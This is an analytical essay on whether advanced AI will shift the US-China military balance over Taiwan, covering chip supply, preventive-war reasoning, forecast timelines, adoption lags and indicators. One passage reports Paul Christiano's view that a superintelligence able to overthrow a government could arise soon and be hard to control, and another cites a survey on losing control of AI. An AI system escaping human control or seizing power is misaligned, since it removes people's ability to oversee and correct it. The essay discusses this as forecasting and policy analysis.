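### Who would keep the advantage in computing power?

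In a war over Taiwan, the United States would probably stay ahead of China in AI at first. Both countries rely on Taiwan for chips, so both would lose new supplies, but the United States would start with about seven times as much AI computing power. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* adds that the United States would almost certainly stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling. It would still have chips from TSMC's factory in Arizona and whatever Intel could make.

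China's advantage is that its own chip factories might keep working through a war, unless the United States bombed them or cut off their supplies. But the chips they make are much worse for now. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips and the systems around them, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He defends export controls, so he has a reason to say they are working.

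The length of the war matters more than who is ahead on the first day. Suppose Chinese factories increased China's computing power by 50 per cent a year while America's stayed the same. The American advantage would fall from sevenfold to about 3.6-fold after 20 months and disappear after almost five years. American factories would also add chips, though perhaps not many. A projection on Finviz gives the United States only 10 per cent of the world chip market, similar to its share in 2020, even with $200 billion of planned spending on plants by 2030.

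Capturing TSMC would help China less than TSMC's share of production suggests. Either side might destroy the factories, and much of the company's know-how lies with engineers who might flee or refuse to cooperate. The Gillis found that dependence on this kind of know-how also made jet engines hard to copy. China might gain more from a settlement. If it blockaded Taiwan or seized an outlying island, the United States might agree to relax its export controls in return for peace, especially if American leaders did not think AI was very important.

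Dependence on Taiwanese chips also affects whether a war starts. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) argues that closer American cooperation with Taiwan on chips could strengthen the "silicon shield", the idea that the United States will defend Taiwan because it needs the factories. But the factories also make Taiwan more valuable to capture. Export controls may weaken China's incentive to avoid war, since China has less to lose if the factories are destroyed when it cannot buy TSMC's best chips anyway.

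### When would AI make it rational to fight sooner?

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be in a worse position later. Political scientists treat it as a commitment problem, an idea that James Fearon set out in a 1995 article. Applied to China and AI, the argument has three premises:

1. China's leaders expect AI to make China weaker relative to the United States.
2. They believe the United States cannot bind itself not to exploit its future strength.
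3. They judge that fighting now would bring more than any deal they could get after the shift.

Under the second premise, the two sides cannot simply negotiate. The United States could promise today to respect Chinese interests in 2035, but nothing would force it to keep the promise once it was stronger. China might therefore prefer to fight while it still had a good chance of winning.

The third premise can be written as a rough inequality, if the shift is close and each side's cost of war is measured as a share of what they are fighting over:

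chance of the shift × fall in China's chance of winning > China's cost of war + America's cost of war

America's cost is included because, even after the shift, the United States would concede something to avoid a war. The higher that cost, the better the deal China could expect by waiting.

Suppose AI would cut China's chance of taking Taiwan from 40 per cent to 10 per cent, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of what is at stake by going to war. If Chinese leaders were certain the shift was coming, they would expect their chance to fall by 30 percentage points. That is more than the two sides' combined war losses of 20 per cent, so they would have a reason to fight. If they thought the shift had only an even chance of happening, the expected fall would be 15 points and they would do better to wait. Doubt about AI forecasts therefore makes a preventive war less attractive.

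The argument applies to whichever state expects to fall behind. If American leaders thought China was about to overtake them, they might want to settle Taiwan's status sooner. A state that expects to gain from AI has an incentive to postpone any crisis until its new weapons are ready.

A war in 2027 would come too early for most AI weapons to matter. Both sides would fight mainly with ships, aircraft and missiles that they already have, though AI could help with planning and hacking. If fear of American AI gives China a reason to attack early, that reason should be strongest after the PLA is ready and before the United States fields the AI. Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI will match top experts in November 2028. If adoption then takes four years, the period would run from about 2028 to late 2032.

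### Do Chinese or American leaders reason this way?

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in the first eleven months of 2026 and discussed AI each time. Their public statements do not fit the preventive-war argument well, although leaders planning such a war would hide their plans.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted limits on the technology, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

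The leaders repeated much of this exchange in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi again called for human control of AI, while Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). They agreed on "minimum guardrails", and Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but did not define it (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). He may have meant only AI in general, which is how his administration uses the term.

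Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work.

None of these agreements would solve the commitment problem. Even with a hotline to prevent accidents and human approval of every strike, one side could still become far stronger than the other. Preventing that would require limits on AI itself, with inspections. The United States moved away from restraint when it tightened its chip controls days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said that competition would not affect the agreement and that American companies needed to keep their lead.

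China's leaders show little sign of accepting the first premise, that AI will leave China weaker. In July, according to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said that the United States wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, and that more restrictions would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. State media would probably say this whatever Xi believed. China's apparent patience is better evidence, because a government that thought its position was about to collapse would have less reason to wait for an election in 2028.

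The third premise looks weak too, at least for an invasion in the near future, because China has little to lose by waiting if its chance of winning today is low. American intelligence agencies wrote in March that Chinese officials recognise a landing would carry a high risk of failure. An American official said in October that "way too many pieces" were still missing.

American leaders worry that China will overtake the United States. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, told senators in March that China aims to displace the United States as the global leader in AI by 2030 (Gabbard (2026)). But in the same statement she said China would probably seek to unify with Taiwan without a conflict, and she did not suggest fighting before 2030. Trump has delayed a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan and called it a "negotiating chip", which he would have little reason to do if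 he wanted to fight China early.

### Which is likely to come first?

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* claims that forecasters have neglected the possibility of a war over Taiwan unrelated to AI. In *AI 2027*, China considers invading or blockading Taiwan only because of the American lead in computing power. The post argues that Xi could attack for older reasons, such as his legacy or a shrinking population, before he or his successor takes advanced AI seriously. Forecasters should therefore say whether their predicted dates assume peace, and estimate how likely a war is.

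The argument is weaker now than when the post appeared. At that time, some of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* had median dates for superintelligence in the 2030s, and by the post's own account, its argument matters less to anyone confident of an earlier date. In spring 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland brought their dates forward, and METR's autumn findings suggested even faster progress. Meanwhile, American officials came to expect an invasion of Taiwan later, if at all.

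A simple calculation shows how much these changes matter. Let the yearly risk of war be constant and unaffected by AI, and count from the end of 2026:

chance that war comes first = 1 − (1 − yearly risk)^(years until the milestone)

| Yearly risk of war | Milestone at end of 2028 | Milestone at end of 2032 | Milestone at end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 11% | 18% |
| 5% | 10% | 26% | 40% |
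| 10% | 19% | 47% | 65% |

A yearly risk of 5 per cent is close to the Metaculus forecast for a full-scale invasion. The 10 per cent row better suits a reader who also counts blockades. The end of 2028 is close to Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts, and the end of 2032 is close to Metaculus's median for AGI.

Using a single early date for advanced AI understates the chance that war comes first. Suppose the AI milestone has a 50 per cent chance of arriving at the end of 2028, a 30 per cent chance at the end of 2032 and a 20 per cent chance at the end of 2036. If the risk of war is 5 per cent a year, the chance that war comes first is 21 per cent, about twice what it would be if the milestone were certain to arrive at the end of 2028. The later dates are less likely, but they leave many more years in which a war could start.

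The October judgement about Taiwan matters less for later AI milestones. If there were no risk of war until January 2028 and a 5 per cent risk each year after that, the chance of war before a milestone at the end of 2028 would fall from 10 to 5 per cent. For a milestone at the end of 2032, it would fall only from 26 to 23 per cent.

The risk of a Taiwan war is large enough to include in an AI forecast, but it should not dominate the forecast. If the risk is 5 per cent a year, the chance of war before January 2030 is 14 per cent. Even if every such war delayed the automated coder past that date, Halstead's 60 per cent chance of an automated coder by then would fall only to about 51 per cent. The true reduction would be smaller, because the automated coder would sometimes arrive before the war.

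A war over Taiwan is much more likely to come before AI shifts the military balance than before AI reaches a technical milestone, because the shift would come later. In the earlier illustrative example, the median fielding date was the start of 2037. If the chance of war is 5 per cent a year, the chance of one before then is 40 per cent. Such a war might use up the missiles and destroy the ships and chip factories on which forecasts of the later balance depend.

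Faster AI progress leaves less time for an unrelated war to start first, but it could also give China a stronger motive to fight if its leaders expected advanced AI soon and thought it would benefit the United States. The calculation leaves out this second effect because it treats the risk of war as independent of AI. If short timelines doubled the annual risk to 10 per cent in 2027 and 2028, the chance of war before the end of 2028 would be 19 per cent, not far below the 26 per cent for a milestone reached at the end of 2032 with the risk at 5 per cent a year.

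## Why do defence analysts and AI-risk researchers disagree about the pace?

The two groups disagree mostly about how long armed forces will take to adopt AI that can help with its own adoption. In the illustrative calculation below, their dates for a military shift are 18 years apart. Thirteen of those years come from different expectations about adoption time, and the other five from different expectations about when this AI will arrive.

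They disagree about five premises:

- what "advanced AI" means, and whether it arrives at one moment
- whether AI can speed up its own adoption
- how far factories, testing and materials limit the pace
- whether a lead in AI models lasts
- whether nuclear deterrence would hold

### What is supposed to arrive, and when?

RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, asked specialists in AI and international security to write about the race to AGI for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Each contributor could define AGI for themselves. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years (2040 to 2055). Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, expected it by the end of 2027.

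Part of that gap comes from their definitions. Brundage defined AGI as AI that does almost every economically valuable task done on a computer better and more cheaply than people, and he took no position on robots. Kreps meant a system that can reason and plan on its own across many fields when the stakes are high and the facts uncertain. She accepted that systems with some of these abilities might come sooner, so Brundage's AGI might be only a forerunner of hers. But he said his date held for almost any reasonable definition, so they also disagreed about the pace of progress. One of his shorter-term forecasts, that AI would be superhuman at almost all coding by the end of 2025, was too early. The AI Futures Project was still waiting for an automated coder in August 2026.

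Some AI-risk researchers include military ability in their definition of superintelligence. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, define it as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including military ones. A forecast of superintelligence in this sense therefore already assumes superhuman military ability. The researchers expect superintelligence soon after human-level AI, and point out that AI went from losing to the weakest Go professionals to always beating the best within a year. But Go, unlike war, has fixed rules and lets a program learn by playing itself millions of times.

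Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon under President Biden, doubts that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive at a single moment. He told ChinaTalk that people tend to stop calling something AI once it works, so they could still be arguing about AGI in 15 years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that participants at a September 2025 meeting in the US Capitol also expected AI's abilities to arrive unevenly.

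Horowitz's point is a good objection to sudden victory, but it doesn't by itself support a late date, because armed forces can start adopting AI earlier if it improves gradually. AI-risk researchers' forecasts don't depend on a single moment of change either. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger accepts that AI will not start improving itself at one fixed time, but expects a recognisable point after which people matter less and progress keeps accelerating. A military forecast depends on how fast the change is compared with a rival's response.

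In November 2026, AI-risk researchers moved their forecasts earlier after METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that AI able to replace an AI company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed it down. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI at that level had been November 2028.

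The forecasters changed their minds partly because their model had failed. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had given under a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's findings implied. This error is a reason to expect faster progress, but also for caution about the new dates.

Other people who study AI expect later dates. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50 per cent. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, which falls within Kreps's range.

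### Can AI speed up its own adoption?

Horowitz's second objection is that governments may be slow to use a laboratory's breakthrough. He worries that American companies will lead the world in AI while the American government adopts it slowly, because of old bureaucracies, the budget system and relations between the president and Congress. China might then benefit from the technology before the United States does, even if it gets it later.

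Richard Danzig, the former navy secretary, made the strongest version of this argument in an interview for OpenAI, one of several that Pruet and colleagues held with security leaders. AI's impact on the military, he said, "is not predominantly dependent on the technology, but on the assimilation process". He compared the problem to putting a feast in front of someone whose jaw is wired shut.

Other interviewees described why officials remain unconvinced about AI. One said officials have enough information about it but lack a "visceral belief" in it, which Pruet and colleagues think only direct experience can supply. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, said decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers. The interviewees have tried to change large organisations, so their accounts of the obstacles are credible. But none of them measured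 how long the obstacles last, and none was confident of predicting the future.

AI-risk researchers reply that people did all the work of adopting past technologies, at human speed. Advanced AI could itself redesign a factory and teach people to work in it, which electricity could not. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) summarises their view that although earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to change how people live, superintelligence would transform the world very soon after it arrived, perhaps fitting a century of technological progress into a decade. If that is right, the historical lags reflect how fast people work and are weak evidence of how quickly AI will be adopted.

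The war in Ukraine provides some evidence for this reply. In the ChinaTalk interview, Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, said an average Ukrainian pilot hits the target with perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of attack drones, and an elite pilot with up to 75 per cent. When AI steers the drone over the last few hundred metres, where jamming often cuts the pilot's signal, the hit rate is above 80 per cent after about 30 minutes of training. An average pilot then needs little more than one drone per hit, down from five to seven. In this case AI removed most of the training that would otherwise have slowed adoption.

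But those pilots belonged to units that already flew drones, and they had strong reasons to accept help because they were at war. Adopting AI did not require changing the chain of command or convincing admirals to give up ships. In peacetime, such changes have often taken years.

Experience with today's AI supports both sides. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the AI chips in the United States could produce several times as much text in one day as all the books ever written contain. Output on that scale has not yet transformed national power, either because the models aren't capable enough or because nobody has learned to use them well. Better models would solve the first problem, as AI-risk researchers expect, but not the second, which Danzig expects to persist.

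### How much do factories, testing and materials matter?

Horowitz said that if AGI were like having 10,000 Einsteins who never got tired, it would produce many scientific breakthroughs. These might include materials that make aircraft harder for radar to detect, batteries good enough for laser weapons, or better ways to find submarines. But he thinks nobody can know in advance which will come when. A forecast that one particular weapon will arrive by 2030 is therefore harder to defend than a forecast that several important weapons will arrive eventually.

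The sea is a good example of the physical limits. Underwater drones cannot rely on radio, so they use clumsy acoustic modems and cannot easily coordinate. Horowitz thinks people would ask AGI to solve this kind of scientific problem. The solution would still have to work in a real ocean, and somebody would have to build the thousands of vehicles that use it.

The best recent evidence about bottlenecks comes from AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that extra labour has already made this research about twice as fast, which rules out the strong form of the sceptics' view that experiments need too much computing power for extra labour to help much. Davidson still thinks it plausible that a shortage of computing power will slow progress later. The result is a poor guide to weapons development, because an AI company can run an experiment on chips it already owns,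 while a missile designer has to build the missile and fire it.

Some dangers from AI don't depend on building new factories. Paul Christiano, who used to lead AI safety work at the US AI Safety Institute, gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nothing slows development (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be very hard for people to control. His forecast is about a government losing to an AI on its own territory. One great power would usually need hardware to defeat another, so the forecast can't be used to date that.

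### Would a lead last?

The best argument for a lasting lead is that self-improving AI gives the most help to the country that has it first. Segal accepts that such systems could widen the gap between the leading AI powers and the countries behind them. He is writing about middle powers that might never catch up, but the same could happen to China if its models improved more slowly than American ones.

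On the other side, Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Horowitz, pointed out that the Soviet Union took about three years to follow the United States in building a hydrogen bomb, while an AI company can follow a rival in about three months by training on its model's outputs. Participants at the meeting in the Capitol added that China prioritizes spreading AI through its existing industries over reaching AGI first. China might therefore get more from a slightly worse model.

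Many AI-risk researchers also doubt that a lead would last, because they expect China to steal the technology behind it. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon builds an automated AI researcher, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model. Christiano wants companies to pause work on better methods until they can protect those methods. Brundage cites RAND's finding that leading companies are years away from reliably stopping skilled state hackers.

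The two groups are closer on this premise than on the others. After a successful theft, both countries would start from the same position, and the one that adopted AI faster would gain the advantage. The AI-risk researchers' reasoning therefore leads to the same worry that Horowitz has about China.

### Would nuclear deterrence hold?

James Fearon makes the case for deterrence in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, arguing that AGI would provide neither a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power nor a perfect defence. Like Winter-Levy and Lalwani, he points out that nobody could test such an attack beforehand and that the defender could use decoys. He adds that the defender could move weapons at random, cut its systems off from networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. Even a state with a huge economic and conventional lead could not safely invade. Fearon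 worries more that AGI would help small groups build weapons of mass destruction or turn societies against themselves.

Aschenbrenner and Pimpale think AI could overcome these defences. Their best reply to Fearon is that he lists only known countermeasures, and a superintelligence might find an attack that none of them stops. No experiment can settle this in advance. But the uncertainty favours deterrence, because an attacker who was 90 per cent sure of success would still accept a one-in-ten chance of nuclear retaliation.

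Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that fear of a disarming strike might lead a government to attack first, even if such a strike is impossible. Brundage shares this concern.

Horowitz thinks such an attack is very unlikely. The attacker would have to believe that AGI is a single end point, that reaching it second is worthless, and that it knows exactly what to hit and when. If it had even a little doubt, it would do better to try to catch up than to start a war with a nuclear power. He adds that states have almost never started a war of this kind without a crisis first.

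The specialists also disagree about whether a fast race is dangerous. Kreps thinks the worst period is the uncertain one before AGI, when states can easily misjudge each other, so moving through it quickly and openly could make war less likely. Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous, because companies and countries cut corners on safety to stay ahead. The answer depends partly on whether rivals would let each other see their progress. Kreps assumes they would, to a moderate degree.

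### The same arithmetic with both sets of assumptions

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The fast forecaster expects AI that can do all white-collar work at the start of 2028, close to the date by which Lifland and colleagues give it even odds. The slow forecaster expects it at the start of 2033, close to Metaculus's median for AGI. Both agree that people working at human speed would need 15 years, the short end of Krepinevich's range for past transitions, to turn it into a force that changes the likely outcome of a war.

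They disagree about how much of that work AI can speed up. Suppose it does part of the work ten times as fast and cannot speed up the rest at all:

adoption lag = 15 × (share AI cannot speed up + share it can ÷ 10)

| Share of the work AI cannot speed up | Adoption lag | Fielded if AI arrives at the start of 2028 | Fielded if AI arrives at the start of 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2 years | Start of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
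| 25% | 4.9 years | Late 2032 | Late 2037 |
| 50% | 8.3 years | Spring 2036 | Spring 2041 |
| 100% | 15 years | Start of 2043 | Start of 2048 |

The fast forecaster predicts 2030, allowing two years for adoption, like the lag in the race ending of *AI 2027*. The slow forecaster predicts 2048, in keeping with Scharre's "several decades". The slow forecaster's date would move five years earlier, to 2043, if they accepted only the earlier arrival of AI, and 13 years earlier, to 2035, if they accepted only the faster adoption.

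A two-year lag is a demanding assumption because it leaves only about seven months of the original 15 years for work that AI can't speed up, including every sea trial, machine tool and political fight. If AI can't speed up a quarter of the work, the lag more than doubles. The slow forecaster's assumption is also extreme, because it means that AI able to do all white-collar work saves an armed force no time. The drones in Ukraine are already evidence against that. It is easier to defend an assumption that AI can't speed up between 25 and 50 per cent of the work, which gives dates from late 2032 to spring 2036 if the AI arrives in 2028.

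Armed forces will also do some of the adoption work before the AI arrives. If they completed six of the 15 years of work by 2033, the slower forecast would fall to 2042. Adoption would still account for seven years of the remaining 12-year gap between the two forecasts.

Kreps's dates lead to a different result. Most of her range falls after the start of 2041, and for any forecast that late, the AI's arrival date explains more of the gap than adoption does. With Erdil's date of 2040, the two matter almost equally.

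These are dates for fielding a force. Whether that force gives anyone an advantage depends on the premises about leads and deterrence. If China steals the model and adopts it just as quickly, both armed forces will change, but the balance between them may not. If Fearon is right, the table doesn't imply any date for a decisive advantage, however short the lag. Two people could therefore agree that the United States will field such a force in 2030 and still disagree about whether it could ever disarm China.

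### Methods and incentives

AI-risk researchers mostly extend trends, while defence analysts mostly compare cases. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) objected to extending trends because many machine-learning trends have been short-lived and further progress would need new technical breakthroughs. It was partly right, since reasoning models were such a breakthrough. But they arrived in autumn 2024, in time to keep progress going, so extending the trend would still have produced a good forecast.

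*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months generally took between six and 18. Todd has a stake in the comparison because he has argued for short AGI timelines, but he also criticises his own forecasts as too slow.

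That record covers only what AI can do, and the military balance also depends on what happens after the technology arrives. Forecasters in the 1990s predicted military technology fairly well but greatly overestimated the advantage it would give the United States. So trends have the better record for predicting when AI arrives, and historical cases for predicting what follows. The cases are limited, though, because none involves a technology that could help plan its own adoption.

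Each group also works under pressures that could bias it. Armed forces pay for much defence research, and they buy ships and aircraft that last for decades, so analysts spend much of their time on gradual change. Many analysts have seen promised revolutions fail. People who think advanced AI is near are more likely to choose a career in AI risk, and their warnings attract more money and attention when the danger looks close. Zweibelson writes of a "tribal battle" between AI factions, in which people's views depend on their affiliation.

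The two groups share some funders. Donors to the RAND programme that co-commissioned the collection include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both known for funding work on AI risk. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings, and the collection includes Fearon's case against the most dramatic military claims about AGI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, paid for the Capitol meeting. A forecaster's funding is a reason to check the forecast's assumptions more carefully, but it can't show that the predicted date is wrong.

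### People who cross the line

Some defence institutions now plan for superintelligence. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a RAND paper on how the United States could secure an advantage on "an uncertain path to superintelligence". The paper recommends spending money now to keep options open, because nobody knows how the next phase will go. A government can follow this advice without accepting that superintelligence will arrive soon.

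Fear of advanced AI has also spread among officials. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*, reports a September survey in which nearly half of the respondents were current or former Defense Department staff. The question was about losing control of AI, so the answers don't show when respondents expect AI to change a war. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* calls *AI 2027* a "speculative smorgasbord" of security concerns, but says that defence intellectuals more broadly share those fears.

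Defence specialists who clearly shortened their own estimates in 2026 are harder to find. The defence press, including Croxton, reported earlier dates for superintelligence in November, but those dates reflect what AI experts think and do not show that military analysts have changed their minds. Gettel, writing in a defence journal, comes closest to combining the two views. He reports that many experts expect AGI by the end of the decade, but calls the timing of its widespread use debatable. A defence analyst who accepts an early arrival but keeps the 15-year lag still gets a military date of 2043, 13 years after the fast forecaster's.

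## Which indicators would show that the balance is shifting?

The most convincing early sign of a shift would be a long series of exercises in which a force with AI beats a similar force without it, followed by costly changes in how armed forces organise themselves. In late 2026 there was little public evidence of either. The number of people using AI tools and the number of drones on order are much easier to track, but both would probably rise even if the balance were not about to shift.

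Good indicators could also settle part of the dispute over adoption time long before 2035 or 2048. If the forecasters who predict a fast shift are right about how much AI speeds up adoption, weapons projects and reorganisations should already be getting much shorter by about 2030.

### What makes an indicator useful

A useful indicator changes before the military balance does, is visible to outsiders, and is hard to fake. Ships sunk in battle are excellent evidence of a shift, but that evidence comes too late for anyone to prepare. Because of secrecy, the easiest indicators for outsiders to observe are large things, such as shipyards, and anything a government must report by law. Disbanding a fighter wing is stronger evidence than television footage of a drone swarm, because a government can film a swarm in an afternoon but is unlikely to disband a wing just to impress a rival.

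The question forecasters most easily forget to ask is whether an indicator would look different if no shift were coming. For example, the number of Pentagon staff using commercial AI tools surged, but office workers in many other organisations were adopting the same tools, so Pentagon use might have risen just as fast even if AI never decides a war.

### Weapons research and budgets

AI should affect weapons research before it affects forces in the field. The best measure of this early effect is how long a weapon takes to go from an agreed requirement to a successful full test, compared with earlier weapons of the same kind. This could be calculated from contract dates and test records, but no government appears to publish a consistent series, so no current figure is available. The nearest substitute is METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, but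 that finding concerns software.

Early results will look too good because the quickest projects finish first. Suppose ten projects start in 2027, and three take 18 months while seven take five years. In 2029 the finished projects will average 18 months, but all ten will eventually average almost four years. Analysts should therefore follow every project from its start, including those that managers later cancel.

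AI's share of the defence budget shows how seriously a government takes the technology. The last broad public estimate of China's military AI spending, CSET's figure of more than $1.6 billion a year, dates from 2020 and is too old to be much help.

AI's share of defence spending also depends on which estimate of total spending the analyst uses. China's official defence budget for 2024 was $232 billion, but *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (2024) puts the true figure at $471 billion and criticises other analysts' estimates of $700 billion for flawed accounting and price comparisons. If China spent $5 billion on military AI, that would be 2.2 per cent of the official budget, 1.1 per cent of the middle estimate and 0.7 per cent of the highest. Contractors can also relabel ordinary software as AI once funding for AI is available. A trend within one country, measured the same way every year,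 is more reliable than a comparison between two countries.

### AI in routine operations

One way to measure how much a force relies on AI is to switch the AI off and see how much worse a unit does its normal work. This is a better measure than the number of users, which shows only access. No results from such tests seem to be public for either country.

American law should produce some better evidence. The Pentagon has to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, as Basumallik and colleagues explain. A system counts as major if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, and systems still in research or testing are excluded. The researchers point out that some of the most powerful systems might have only a few users. The rule would not cover an exceptional model used by a team of 40 military hackers, though that model could matter more than one that a million people use to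 draft memos.

The Pentagon must also send Congress an unclassified notice within 30 days of waiving its review rules for autonomous weapons, explaining why it did so. A run of waivers would suggest that commanders wanted these weapons faster than the normal process allowed. But Congress need not publish the notices, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the rules within 90 days. If the new rules are looser, fewer weapons may need waivers, so the number of waivers could fall even as autonomous weapons spread.

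### Autonomous weapons and production

The most useful indicators for autonomous weapons are the number of working systems that units have received and the cost of destroying a target with them. The latest figures for the Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme are about 90,000 drones in the first two rounds and a target price of about $3,000. The PLA does not publish a count.

A weapon's price alone doesn't show how efficient it is. If a $3,000 drone hits its target 20 per cent of the time, each hit costs $15,000. If better software raises the price to $5,000 and the hit rate to 80 per cent, each hit costs $6,250, less than half as much, even though the drone costs two-thirds more.

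Drone counts also need to be broken down by range. Former CIA analyst John Culver, one of three experts in Brookings' *Who holds the advantage*, thinks many drones that have succeeded in Ukraine would be irrelevant in a war over Taiwan unless the PLA were already fighting on the island in large numbers. He adds that China has also developed many long-range military drones.

Production rates matter most in a long war. Analysts can estimate them from contracts, delivery records and satellite images of shipyards, then compare them with how fast a war would use up weapons. Recent assessments favour China. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026) reports a Washington consultancy's finding that China now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States. In August, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* (2026) judged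 that the depleted American arsenal could no longer deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Culver thinks China almost certainly has the advantage if the side whose key munitions last longer wins.

These are reasons to worry about the balance, but they are weak evidence that AI is changing it. The United States used up many of its interceptors against Iran, and China built its shipbuilding industry long before current AI models existed. To isolate AI's effect, analysts would have to compare factories that use it heavily with similar ones that do not. Comparisons of military strength also depend on the unit used. China's navy has more ships than the American navy but only about half the tonnage, according to Michael O'Hanlon, another of the Brookings experts.

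### Doctrine and exercises

New technology starts to look like a revolution in military affairs when armed forces give up old ways of fighting. Analysts can look for eliminated headquarters, new career paths, and exercises in which the opposing commander is free to try anything. The evidence of such change in the United States is modest so far, because the Army's autonomous artillery battery and companies are still experiments.

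Chinese exercises are harder to interpret because outsiders often see only what the PLA wants to show. Foreign crews who meet Chinese forces unexpectedly can provide better evidence, because the PLA has much less control over how a pilot reacts when a foreign aircraft appears. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a study of whether the PLA is ready for battle, draws on first-hand accounts from military personnel and officials in countries including the United States, Japan, India and Taiwan.

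Changes in organisation can mislead as well. Culver says Xi has dismissed at least 53 per cent of China's three- and four-star officers since 2024. The new commanders might be more willing to use AI, but the dismissals themselves are evidence of political turmoil rather than a new way of fighting. New manuals are also weak evidence, because they take little effort to write. If the US Navy replaced piloted aircraft on its carriers with combat drones, that would be stronger evidence, because the admirals would be giving up something they value.

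### Exchange ratios

An exchange ratio compares what each side loses in a fight. Real combat gives the best figures, such as the hit rates of AI-guided drones in Ukraine and the cost of shooting down Iran's drones. But governments exaggerate enemy losses, and these figures don't come from a war between the United States and China.

Analysts can also model outcomes that would matter in a particular war, such as how long strikes could keep an enemy's runways closed. Defense News' *RAND Says US Facing Tough Fight With China* (2015) reports a RAND study's estimate that American strikes could have closed the runways at Chinese air bases near Taiwan for about eight hours in 1996. By 2010, better guided weapons had raised that to two or three days.

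China's air defences improved over the same period. By 2010 it had about 200 launchers for advanced anti-aircraft missiles, some with ranges of up to 200 kilometres. American aircraft could do much more damage if they reached the bases, but reaching them had become more dangerous. An analyst who tracked only one of these measures could easily have misjudged the overall trend.

Similarly, a war game cannot show whether Chinese units are competent if its designers assume that they are. Heath (2025), in *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness*, notes that simulated Chinese forces often inflict heavy losses on American forces defending Taiwan. He doubts that the real PLA could turn its equipment into that much fighting power.

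### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Progress here would be the most important warning of a decisive advantage. For submarines, the ideal measure is the share of an enemy's fleet that a navy can follow at once, and for how long. Only navies have this information, and even the navy doing the tracking may not know how many submarines it has missed. Each navy can get a partial answer by hunting its own submarines in exercises, but it has strong reasons to keep the result secret.

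In the Brookings exchange, all three experts still gave the United States the lead under the sea. Culver reports that China is investing heavily in patrol aircraft, undersea sensors and autonomous vehicles to find submarines. Bruce Jones thinks China already outperforms the United States in large undersea drones. These are signs of China's effort, but drones that can cross an ocean may still be unable to detect quiet submarines.

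The undersea balance could also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Almost half of the roughly 50 US Navy submarines that Culver counts are Los Angeles-class attack submarines, the newest of which entered service in 1996. As these boats retire, the fleet could shrink because construction is slow. Analysts looking for AI's effect should therefore track how well each side finds submarines separately from how many it has.

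For mobile missiles, the interval between sightings matters a great deal. Suppose a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour. An hour after a satellite sees it, the launcher could be anywhere within about 5,000 square kilometres. If satellites see it every ten minutes, the area is only about 140 square kilometres. Looking six times as often cuts the search area by a factor of 36, because the area grows with the square of the time:

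search area = π × (speed × time between sightings)²

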